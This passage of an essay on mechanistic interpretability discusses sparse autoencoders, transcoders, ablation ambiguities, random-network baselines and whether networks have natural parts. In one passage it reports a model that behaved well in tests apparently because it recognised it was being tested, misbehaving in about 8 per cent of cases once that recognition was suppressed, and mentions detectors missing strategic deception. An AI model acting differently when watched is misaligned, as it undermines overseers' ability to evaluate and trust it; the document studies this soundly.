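Olah notes that an ordinary transcoder is limited in how far it can diverge from the network, because it has to match the result after every layer. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom to diverge, since their latents can write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example from a toy model of Boolean logic with a known circuit. The transcoder replaced a computation of several successive steps with a sum of one-step computations that produced the same behaviour,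 so reading its circuit as a record of the network's reasoning would miss the intermediate steps.

### From toys to language models

SPD gives the clearest evidence that success on toy models may not carry over to larger ones. It recovered the planted columns almost perfectly, but its random removals were too weak a test in larger models, a problem that had not appeared in the toy models.

Toy networks also tend to meet the assumptions of the methods tested on them. The planted features are often independent, each with a single direction, and the experimenters know how many there are. Tracr gives each of a program's variables its own coordinates, so a decomposition method doesn't have to handle superposition. A method could do well on such networks because they are easy to divide.

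Failures on toy models have been more informative. Absorption appeared in a model with four features, and Chanin and colleagues then found it in every language-model SAE they tested. But a failure may come from poor tuning, and a mismatch with the known algorithm is not always a failure, as the two programs for XOR show. The memorising latent is a stronger case because it gives the wrong output when the input changes slightly, so it can't be defended as an alternative description of the same layer.

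## Testing an explanation when its parts are in doubt

An explanation of a network breaks it into parts and describes what each part does, and the explanation's predictions depend on both the decomposition and the descriptions. Suppose a researcher labels a latent "French text" and predicts that ablating it will stop a model from answering in French. The prediction assumes that the label is right and that the latent is all the model uses to represent French. If the model still answers in French, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the result doesn't show which. Sharkey and colleagues allow researchers to revise either the description or the decomposition. Nobody has an independent test of the decomposition, which would make it much easier to choose between the two.

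### Duhem's problem

The physicist Pierre Duhem described this difficulty early in the twentieth century. He argued that nobody can test a hypothesis by itself, because it yields a prediction only together with other assumptions, such as how the instruments work. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the problem with two planets. Newton's mechanics predicted the wrong orbit for Uranus, but astronomers kept the mechanics and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also deviated from the predictions, astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and the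 deviation had no good explanation until Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

A researcher whose latent explains too little is in a similar position. There may be another latent that nobody has noticed, or the label may be wrong. In one respect the astronomers were better off, since they agreed on what would count as a planet, whereas researchers don't agree on what counts as a part of a network. In another respect they were worse off. Researchers can rerun a network as often as they like and overwrite any value inside it, so they can often find out which assumption failed. (The encyclopedia separates Duhem's problem from a different one, in which several theories pass the same tests. Networks have that problem too, even under causal interventions.)

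### One feature in two latents

Suppose a network represents "the text is French" with a single direction d, and this feature adds 1.0 to the score for answering in French. An SAE has learned two latents, A and B, that both write along d and activate on French text. A supplies 0.6 of the effect and B supplies 0.4.

Correct measurements can suggest that a network has two mechanisms when it has only one. Suppose a researcher studying such a network finds a part, A, reads the texts that activate it most strongly, and labels it "French text". Based on the label, the researcher predicts that ablating A will lower the score by 1.0, but the score falls by only 0.6. A therefore seems to be a partial cause, with another mechanism supplying the rest. The researcher then finds a second part, B, and ablating it lowers the score by 0.4. Because the two effects add up to exactly 1.0, the account with two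 mechanisms looks confirmed.

Changing the labels can't fix this. A narrower label for A, such as "French text with accents", fails because A also activates on French text without accents. A vaguer one, such as "contributes to French", fits the measurements but doesn't distinguish A from B, and there is no difference between them for a label to describe. The researcher has to treat A and B as one unit, which means changing the decomposition.

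There is a good reason to merge A and B in this example, because later layers receive only the sum 0.6d + 0.4d and can't respond to A's share differently from B's. But two real mechanisms, such as one that recognises French vocabulary and one that recognises French grammar, could also write along d and produce the same three ablation results. To tell these cases apart, we need inputs that activate one mechanism without the other, for example English words in French word order. If A and B still rise and fall together on such inputs, the case for merging them is stronger.

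Thresholds make the errors worse. Suppose the model answers in French whenever the feature adds more than 0.5. Ablating A leaves 0.4 and the model switches to English, so A looks necessary. Ablating B leaves 0.6 and the model still answers in French, so B looks irrelevant. An SAE trained with another random seed might split the feature into three latents of about 0.33 each. Ablating any one of them leaves about 0.67, so all three look irrelevant, and the researcher may conclude that the model represents French somewhere else.

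Splits in real SAEs are rarely this tidy. With feature splitting, each narrow latent covers only some of the inputs. The latents that jointly rebuild a dominant principal component also have parts that cancel each other out, so ablating one of them does damage that has little to do with the network. In the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, such latents accounted for 2 to 66 times their share of total ablation importance. Ablating one latent from an SAE on GPT-2 could raise the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 17 per cent. A researcher could easily mistake this increase for evidence of a crucial mechanism.

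### The error term

An SAE's latents never reproduce an activation exactly, and the error e is what they miss. If researchers leave e out, they are studying a damaged version of the network. Many circuit studies therefore add it back as a separate part, called an error node.

The software library *circuit-tracer* draws such circuits with transcoders, using a method introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025). For a given prompt, it computes the direct effect of every active latent, error node and input token on the other latents and on the output scores. The error nodes make the effects add up to the correct totals, but they have no description, and Sharkey and colleagues say they contain "everything else". A strong arrow from an error node to the answer means that something unidentified at that layer affected the answer. The graph also has no arrows leading into error nodes, so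 a computation that passes through one appears to begin there.

Ablation results can depend on how the experimenter treats the error. Suppose latent A supplies 0.6 of the French feature, latent B supplies 0.3, and the last 0.1 is in the error, e. If e stays in, ablating both latents lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.1, so the explanation is missing something. If the experimenter drops e, the score starts at 0.9 and falls to 0, and the two latents appear to be the whole cause.

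The best-known estimate of how much the error harms performance is still the 2024 result for GPT-4. With an SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Sharkey and colleagues also cite a 2024 test on GPT-2 Small, in which replacing activations with SAE reconstructions lowered performance by 10 per cent when the SAEs had been trained on data for the task, and by 40 per cent when they had been trained on general text.

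Newer SAEs can look far better than this if one only reads the variance they explain. Delisle and Tan's SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B explain 99.96 per cent. But almost all the variance in that model lies along one direction, which the SAEs reconstruct nearly perfectly. When the error along that direction is negligible,

unexplained share outside the direction ÷ unexplained share overall ≈ 1/(1 − w)

where w is the direction's share of the variance. For GPT-2, w is 0.970, so the factor is about 33. For Qwen the factor is about 890, and the SAEs miss 33 per cent of everything else. Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs missed between 12 and 33 per cent, depending on the model. Removing the dominant direction before training cut the error on Qwen by about a third, but in the other models they tested it helped by less than 5 per cent.

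These are shares of variance, and the share of a particular behaviour that depends on the error could be much smaller or much larger. The error might have no effect on later layers, or it might include the one direction that determines the answer. It isn't pure noise, since Engels and colleagues could predict much of its direction and size from the activation with a linear function (cited in Sharkey and colleagues). Researchers can measure the error's role in a given circuit by ablating the error nodes and reporting how much of the behaviour disappears.

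### Compensation by other parts

A prediction can also fail because the rest of the network compensates for the ablation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes cases in which an ablation leaves behaviour unchanged because redundant pathways take over. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect.

Suppose an early layer adds 1.0 to the French score, and a later layer adds 0.4 only when the early layer's contribution is missing. Ablating the early layer then lowers the score by 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, the same result as with the split latent. The decomposition and the label are both right, but the prediction was wrong because it assumed that everything else would stay the same. Holding the later layer at its original output during the ablation would produce the full drop of 1.0.

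*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that an analysis may find a pathway that really affects a behaviour, such as an MLP layer that retrieves facts about Paris, but miss others that contribute to it.

So a drop of 0.6 where the researcher expected 1.0 has at least four possible explanations, and different experiments can separate them:

| Possible fault | Next experiment | Result if this is the fault |
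|---|---|---|
| two real causes | find inputs with only one of them | the latents come apart |
| split feature | ablate A together with latents that write nearly the same direction | drop of 1.0 |
| part of the feature in the error | remove direction d altogether, including from e | drop of 1.0 |
| compensation | repeat with later layers held fixed | drop of 1.0 |

It is best to ablate the neighbouring latents before removing d altogether, because removing d gives a drop of 1.0 for a split feature as well. Each experiment also depends on its own assumptions, such as how similar two directions must be to count as neighbours. Several faults may occur together, and then no single experiment will recover the full 1.0.

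### Interpretable latents in random networks

Explanations can also pass tests too easily. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a similar demonstration with a version of the language model BERT that had random weights. When the model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. A correction for the number of tests would remove those correlations. It is harder to rule out findings that are large compared with chance but no larger than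 in a random network.

SAEs can produce such findings. To test whether a latent is interpretable, researchers usually have a language model read texts that activate the latent and write a description. A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other texts, and the accuracy of its predictions is the interpretability score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They randomised all the weights in some versions and kept the trained embeddings in another.

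The control kept the trained weights but replaced the embedding with fresh noise every time a token appeared, so a repeated word got a different embedding each time. For the largest model, the control scored near chance, while scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that the scores clearly separate trained from random one-layer transformers.

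This probably happens because a random network doesn't destroy the structure of its input. A word that always has the same embedding still leaves a recognisable trace after several random layers, and words in ordinary text are sparse, since most words are absent at any position. An SAE can learn a latent for the word "Paris" from these traces. The description "the word Paris" will be accurate and score well, even though the network was never trained. Heap and colleagues show in toy models that random networks could preserve sparse structure or even add to it, but they leave open which happens in transformers.

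A high interpretability score therefore means that someone has accurately described when a latent activates. It doesn't show that the network learned the property or that any later layer uses it, which is why Joshi and colleagues put these scores on the lowest rung of the causal ladder. A trained network's latents could still be real parts of it rather than artefacts. "The word Paris" may be a good part of both the trained and the random network. As Heap and colleagues point out, a random network also does some computation, and an SAE may describe it faithfully.

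Other measurements do distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. A latent that activates on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract properties. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise. Stability also distinguishes the two, since far fewer latents recurred across seeds on a random GPT-2 than on a trained one.

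### Dictionaries with random parts

One can also randomise the dictionary instead of the network. In 2023, Huben and colleagues found that SAE latents had higher interpretability scores than the baselines of the time, even when scored on randomly chosen texts rather than the texts that activated each latent most. The SAE latents were also sparser than the baselines, so Huben and colleagues think that scoring on random texts understated the latents' advantage.

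*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses three baselines that are themselves SAEs. The first freezes random decoder directions and trains the encoder. The second freezes random encoder weights, so training can only adjust when each latent switches on and what it adds to the output. The third, called soft-frozen, lets the decoder directions move but keeps their cosine similarity with their random starting points at 0.8 or above. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents. The editing score measures whether swapping latents can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing other facts about it.

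| SAE | Variance explained (JumpReLU, 160 active latents) | Editing score (BatchTopK, various sparsities) |
|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| frozen encoder | 0.60 | about 0.63 |

A probe that had to recognise a concept from one latent scored 0.70 with both the frozen-decoder SAE and the fully trained SAE, each with 225 active latents. It scored 0.65 with the frozen-encoder SAE, and chance was 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the size of the dictionary inflates these results, because some of its tens of thousands of latents will match almost any concept by accident. On interpretability, a soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and a fully trained one 0.90.

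Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. That is fair for the soft-frozen version, but the others were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. The soft-frozen version also isn't very random. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can turn until its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6 without breaking the 0.8 limit, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. With 73,728 latents to choose from, the soft-frozen version can still learn a lot. The comparison does show that these scores hardly change when every decoder direction has to stay close to a random one, so they are poor evidence that an SAE has found exactly the right directions.

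A synthetic test supports this more directly. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. A BatchTopK SAE had latents with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent, so the data contained enough information to find the features. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other types 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common features. Every type still explained about 71 per cent of the variance.

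The planted features were independent, whereas a language model's features presumably are not, and 71 per cent is lower than many SAEs achieve on real activations. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of the method itself. They suggest that a new type of SAE should have to beat the frozen baselines by a wide margin.

### Tests of usefulness

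One response is to judge the parts by what people can do with them and set aside whether they are real. Sharkey and colleagues think highly of such tests, particularly when an interpretability method is compared with other methods on tasks its developers did not pick. They think current methods have not proved consistently useful under those conditions.

SAEBench is a set of standard tests that measure how well an SAE's latents detect concepts, how well they separate them, and how easily the latents can be described. According to Delisle and Tan, its developers found that better reconstruction at the same sparsity did not reliably improve these results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents as inputs to probes. Sharkey and colleagues mention a success from this work, in which one latent tracked the property labelled in a standard language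 dataset more accurately than the official labels did. But Korznikov and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that SAEs generalise poorly across tasks. They also cite negative results on practical applications that a Google DeepMind team published in 2025.

When an SAE has no good latent for a concept, the failure is as hard to interpret as any other failed prediction. Sharkey and colleagues list several possible reasons. The network may not represent the concept the way people think of it, the dictionary may be too small, or the SAE may have been trained on the wrong text. In their example of the last, SAEs trained on pretraining-style text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had them. Someone who had tested only the first kind might have concluded that the model has no separate unit for refusal.

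Success is also ambiguous, since SAEs with random decoder directions could edit facts moderately well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore argues that usefulness benchmarks need a random baseline as much as any other test does. Joshi and colleagues point out that success on a convenient proxy doesn't show when the method will keep working on new inputs.

Researchers who still find SAEs valuable often want to use them to discover unknown concepts. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends this use. It is reasonable to treat known and unknown concepts differently. If a concept is known and has labelled examples, an ordinary probe can train on the labels, so an SAE that never saw them is at a disadvantage. If nobody knows what to look for, there are no labels to train a probe on. The latent that outperformed its dataset's labels shows what a discovery might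 look like, because it could point people to mistakes in the labels. But a dictionary with split and mixed latents can still suggest a true hypothesis, which people then have to confirm by other means. Success at discovery is therefore only weak evidence that an SAE's latents are a network's real parts, even though it is a good reason to use SAEs.

### How to keep a test informative

Duhem's problem is most harmful when researchers decide what to blame after seeing the result, because they can then defend almost any explanation. Fixing the predictions in advance limits this. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that an interpretation should specify what will happen under conditions nobody has tried. For the French latent, a researcher could write down beforehand that ablating it will lower the score by at least 0.9 on French prompts and by less than 0.1 on Spanish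 ones. The researcher should also list what to check, in order, if the drop is too small: neighbouring latents, the error term, compensation, and only then a new label.

Any revision made to rescue an explanation should yield a new prediction. Adding a planet to save Newton's mechanics was justified because the calculation showed astronomers where to look for it. Likewise, a researcher who blames a failed prediction on a split feature should identify the missing latent and predict what ablating both latents will do on prompts that weren't used to find it.

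It also helps to test rival decompositions on the same claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a way to set this up, in which researchers state the queries an explanation has to answer, the kinds of explanation they allow, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The score of an explanation is its average error,

L = average over queries of D(the network's answer, the explanation's answer)

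Interchange intervention accuracy, for example, is 1 − L when the queries are swaps between inputs and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. To compare neurons, SAE latents and pieces of the weights, researchers would keep the queries and D fixed and change only the kind of explanation. The queries then can't refer to the units of one decomposition, because "What happens if we ablate latent A?" has no meaning for someone who uses neurons. "What happens if we translate the prompt into Spanish?" and "What happens if we remove direction d from layer 12?" can be used with all three. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them, and they may need more varied queries to choose among them. Dropping difficult queries won't help, since any explanation that gave correct predictions for all the old queries will also give correct predictions for the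 remaining ones.

Random networks should go through the same analysis as the trained one. If *k* out of *B* random networks score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1), so 20 random networks are enough to get below 0.05 if none of them does as well. For large models, some controls take less compute, such as reinitialising a single block, shuffling the labels or applying a random rotation to the activations at one layer. These controls rule out different explanations, and a network with random layers and trained embeddings, for instance, shows how much of a finding was already in the embeddings.

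Finally, the test needs data that had no influence on the dictionary, the labels or the strength of the intervention. If all the French text so far came from news sites, French recipes will test the label "French text" far better than more news would. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its rules because the purpose of such work is to generate hypotheses. The exemption is sensible as long as people present the results as hypotheses, but Sharkey and colleagues say the field has too often presented them as conclusions.

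## Whether there must be one right decomposition

Two decompositions of the same network may be equally good for answering every query. Someone who thinks the network has a single correct set of parts will take the tie as a sign that the queries were too easy, while someone who doubts this may be content to keep both. Ranking decompositions by sparsity, stability or description length can't show who is right, because the top-ranked one need not be correct or unique.

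### Joints and natural kinds

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates says that a good thinker divides a subject at its natural joints rather than hacking through the parts like a clumsy butcher. Sharkey and colleagues use the same image for decomposing networks. It expresses the realist view that the joints exist before anyone looks for them, so a convenient division can still be wrong.

Philosophers call such divisions natural kinds. Gold is a standard example. Someone who measures the melting point of one pure sample can predict the melting point of every other, because all gold consists of atoms with 79 protons. Objects that weigh more than a kilogram have almost nothing else in common, so they don't form a natural kind. Jade seemed to be one until nineteenth-century chemists showed that the name covers two minerals with different compositions.

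Realists can apply the same test to a network. If a unit is a natural part, what researchers learn about it from some inputs should also hold on inputs they didn't use to find it. A unit that groups two different things together, as the word "jade" groups two minerals, will pass the test at first but later behave in two different ways.

The early papers on circuits took a realist view. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues made three claims they called speculative: that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The last claim matters most for realism, since a part that keeps appearing in different networks is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

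Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract, so how faithfully a given explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. But several explanations could be perfectly faithful, as the two programs for XOR are, so realism about explanations doesn't establish that there is only one.

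The strongest evidence against a unique decomposition would be two sets of parts that both pass tests with adversarial ablation and unfamiliar inputs, but that nobody can translate into each other. Existing methods that find different parts with different random seeds provide weaker evidence, because they also fail some of these tests.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world itself has natural divisions, so many different minds in the same environment will converge on roughly the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that, under certain conditions, one model's concepts must also be present in another's.

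Suppose Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Their models make the same predictions but may explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable Λ is a natural latent (which has nothing to do with the latents of an SAE) if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
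- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone determines Λ: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Temperature is an example. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two distant portions of a gas in equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from either portion, and once we know it, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion give no further information about the other.

If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of whatever mediating variable Bob uses. All the information that X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through Bob's variable, and Alice's variable is part of that shared information, because we can compute it from either observation alone. No weaker condition would guarantee this. Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, since each trivially mediates, so Alice's variable has to be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

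Natural latents don't always exist. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin flip and X₂ is a copy of it that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Alice can use X₁ as her hidden variable and Bob X₂. Both models are correct, but neither variable determines the other, and no exact natural latent exists. The theorem also covers approximate natural latents, with the error measured in bits, but here Bob's variable leaves 0.47 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about Alice's.

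Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to split what they observe. For example, they might observe a picture of four pixels in two rows. The two pixels in each row always match, and each row is black or white at random, independently of the other. If they split the picture into left and right halves, each half shows both colours, and the natural latent is the pair of colours. If they split it into top and bottom halves, the halves are independent, and the only natural latent is a constant, which carries no information. Which variables are natural therefore depends on how the observations are divided, and somebody has to choose that division before applying the theorem.

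Natural latents also leave open how a network carries the concepts it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) takes from the philosophy of mind a distinction between a representation's content and its vehicle. The content is what the representation stands for, such as temperature, and the vehicle is whatever inside the system carries that content, such as a direction. Natural latents concern content. Two networks could both represent temperature, one along a line and the other along a curve, and calculate it by different algorithms. The natural latents theorem guarantees that some function translates between the two representations, but it doesn't limit how complicated that function is, and Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that a translation proves little if any function is allowed. So the hypothesis could tell researchers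 which concepts to look for without telling them how to divide the activations or weights.

Wentworth and Lorell cite three pieces of evidence that convergence is common. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, people can interpret much of what they find in networks, and researchers can merge or graft separately trained networks. Those networks learned from similar data, which is consistent with the hypothesis because it attributes convergence to a shared environment. The hypothesis would be less plausible if models that predict the same things equally well often lacked each other's concepts, meaning that no function of one model's internal state could recover the other's concepts.

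### Doubts about features as atoms

Lewis Smith (2024), in *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, criticises a form of realism that was influential in research on SAEs. He accepts that networks represent many features as directions, but doubts that practically all features have this form and that people can understand each direction separately. If both were true, a long enough list of labelled directions would be a complete account of a network.

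Smith argues, in part, that a unit can have a clear function without standing for anything outside the network. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter may correspond to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network contains something similar, researchers who label units by the texts that activate them will probably give it a misleading label or none.

His second argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can follow a rule without containing a statement of it. In Gross and colleagues' small transformers, for example, attention picks out the largest integer, but no activation has to represent the rule "choose the largest". Smith's own illustration is a chess program that picks a move after a long search. The program records the move but may not record the reasons for it in any single place.

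There is also a risk of infinite regress. If a network understands a concept by switching on a feature for it, it seems that something else must understand the feature. In a later review of his essay, Smith says this objection was probably always fatal to versions of the hypothesis in which people can understand every feature, and that he should have said in the title that the hypothesis is wrong.

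That goes too far. The regress shows that a list of labels can't be a full explanation, but a direction could still get its meaning from what activates it and how later layers use it, without anything inside the network interpreting it. Smith himself says that functions give representations their meaning. The argument about unstated rules is stronger, but it mainly concerns activations. In Gross and colleagues' transformers, the rule is in the weights that set the attention, so someone could agree with Smith about SAEs and still expect the weights to have natural parts.

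Defenders of features can reply that a layer can store a very large number of them linearly, as the mathematical bounds in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) show. This makes the hypothesis possible, but networks may not use their capacity this way.

When readers asked what could refute the hypothesis, Smith suggested finding a structure that a model clearly uses in an algorithm but that one-dimensional features describe badly, such as the circles that represent weekdays and months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues moved a model's hidden state along such a circle and found that its answers to modular addition problems changed predictably. One could save the hypothesis by counting a circle as a feature, but it would then predict less.

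Smith also thought that strong versions of the hypothesis predict a set of true features that a large, well-tuned SAE should settle on, perhaps with an abrupt change in the graphs as researchers vary its settings. He knew of no sign of this, even in toy models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have since found such a sign in a toy model by measuring the overlap between latents, but it was much less distinct in Gemma 2 2B.

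His doubts would look much weaker if someone produced a stable list of features for a language model and used it to predict the model's outputs on new kinds of input, without running the original layers. Reconstructing one layer well would not be enough, because the remaining layers could still compute things the list doesn't explain.

### Mechanisms at several levels

Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a neural network must have one true decomposition. Drawing on Carl Craver and other philosophers of science, they define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. One mechanism can contain others. For example, a neuron's firing is a single step in the mechanism of a reflex, but the firing also has its own mechanism, which involves ion channels. Both mechanisms are real, and having smaller parts does not make the second more real.

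Williams and colleagues argue that researchers regard feature splitting as a problem partly because they assume that only one level of detail can be correct. Williams and colleagues would judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and would expect the best choice to vary with the purpose.

Nesting can reconcile two decompositions only if each small part belongs to one of the large parts, as ion channels belong to neurons. SAE latents often don't nest this neatly, because larger dictionaries combine features as well as splitting them, and absorption leaves gaps in general latents. Nesting can't reconcile two dictionaries of the same size trained from different seeds, because they aren't at different levels.

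Attention shows a similar mismatch. Bushnaq and colleagues found a query subcomponent that controls attention to recent tokens. Its weights are spread across several heads, and each of those heads also contains parts of other subcomponents, so we can't form the heads by grouping whole subcomponents, or the subcomponents by grouping whole heads. We could split both into smaller pieces that fit either division, but pieces small enough to fit every possible division would be individual weights.

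Besides nesting, Williams and colleagues appeal to explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding often requires several models that cut across each other and serve different aims. This could justify using both heads and subcomponents, since heads are convenient for seeing which tokens the model attends to, and subcomponents are better for removing a behaviour that several heads share. But pluralism doesn't explain why runs with different seeds give different decompositions, because the researcher had the same aim in both runs.

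Some of these disagreements are harmless because the two descriptions are equivalent. For example, researchers can convert the two programs for XOR into each other, or one choice of axes into another when several subcomponents are always active together. Other disagreements are harder to dismiss. When Li compared SAEs trained from different seeds, fixed combinations of latents from one almost never reproduced the effect of a poorly matched latent from the other. If two decompositions predict different results for the same intervention, at least one is wrong, whatever purpose it serves.

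Pluralists can agree, because they don't have to accept every decomposition. They can reject Braun and colleagues' specialist networks, for instance, which would fail a causal test. There would be evidence against pluralism if researchers with different aims and methods kept arriving at the same units, and if those units were also the best for controlling a model, predicting its behaviour and detecting deception. There would then be little reason to think that the choice of decomposition depends on the aim.

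### Choosing the parts by the task

Leask and colleagues concluded that researchers should choose the size of an SAE to suit their task. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) goes further, explaining why the company's interpretability team shifted away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now starts from a problem in AI safety, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

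Its main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent, but the model had also become much better at recognising when somebody was testing it. Anthropic's researchers took a direction d associated with this recognition and subtracted it from the activations,

x′ = x − αd

where α sets the strength. The model then misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. The researchers had derived the best direction from just one pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. They had no need to divide the rest of the activation into parts, so they never had to ask which division was right.

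A method can clearly fail the standard of being useful, even if "useful" may sound vague. Google DeepMind predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable latents would generalise better to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. They did better at unsupervised discovery, such as finding that a model represents which entities it can recall facts about. By contrast, the team says it spent months improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity but learned little about whether SAEs could give an interpretable account of any activation, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable.

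Performance on a task can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly states that it should lie. The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss strategic deception. The team recommends checking regularly whether the task still tracks the real goal, but a hidden flaw may appear only when conditions change.

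Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the goal of full understanding partly because researchers who know why a method works have a better chance of seeing when it will stop working. He compares such understanding to using a debugger instead of adding print statements and guessing from the output. He also disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback. For example, researchers can replace a unit's activations with values predicted from its explanation and measure how much the model's performance drops.

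Gao admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, and that full understanding may be impossible. One commenter objects that models contain much of the world's detail, more than a person can hold in mind. Even to answer one question with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could change the answer. This limits what a person can understand, but a network could still have exactly one correct decomposition, with too many parts for anyone to grasp.

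Another objection is that people can't always foresee which knowledge will be useful. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict a theory's practical effects before inventing it. *A Pragmatic Vision* does allow for curiosity-driven research, but recommends limiting the time spent on it and then looking for a task that confirms the findings.

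Pragmatists can leave open whether a network has a unique set of parts, so it is hard to refute them by finding one. A single decomposition would count against choosing the parts by the task if it matched or beat the specialised choices on a wide range of unrelated tasks, including ones that nobody had in mind when developing it. Realists could then explain its success by saying that its parts were the network's real parts. In Leask and colleagues' experiments, the best dictionary size varied between datasets, which favours the pragmatists for now.

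### Systems without natural parts

A network might also have no natural parts above the level of single neurons or weights. Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the idea of natural parts a usable meaning. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its subsystems are much stronger than interactions between them. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently over short periods, and over longer periods it responds only to the overall state of the others.

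His example is heat in a building. Suppose the building has two rooms with two cubicles each. A cubicle exchanges heat at a rate of 1 with the other cubicle in its room and at a rate of 0.01 with each cubicle in the other room. A temperature difference within a room halves every 0.34 units of time, while a difference between the rooms takes about 17 units to halve. This makes the rooms natural parts. If all the rates were 1, every difference would halve in 0.17 units, and no way of pairing the cubicles would be better than another.

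Researchers can look for a similar pattern in a network by removing two groups of units, A and B, separately and together. The interaction between them is

effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

A network lacks natural parts if, however we group its units, the interactions between groups are about as strong as those within them. This is a matter of degree. Many weak interactions can also add up to a large effect, as in the worst-case tests of weight decompositions, so whether a network counts as having natural parts depends on how much error we tolerate.

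Simon argued that evolution favours systems made of stable units. He imagined two watchmakers who build watches from 1,000 pieces and whose unfinished work falls apart when a customer interrupts them. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption at each piece, a watchmaker who assembles the whole watch in one go will finish about 4 attempts in 100,000, while one who first builds stable units of ten pieces will finish each unit about 90 per cent of the time. But training a neural network changes all the weights a little at a time, and an interruption doesn't destroy the progress so far. If trained networks are nearly decomposable, it is probably for another reason, such as that different inputs require different computations.

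Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, propose a test for whether a classifier decomposes. They make one copy of the network for each class and learn which half of the neurons or channels to delete from it, leaving the remaining weights unchanged. The combined classifier picks the class whose copy gives it the highest score. To pass, a network has to meet three conditions:

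- The combined classifier disagrees with the original on at most 10 per cent of the inputs near a decision boundary, meaning the fifth of inputs on which the original's top two scores are closest.
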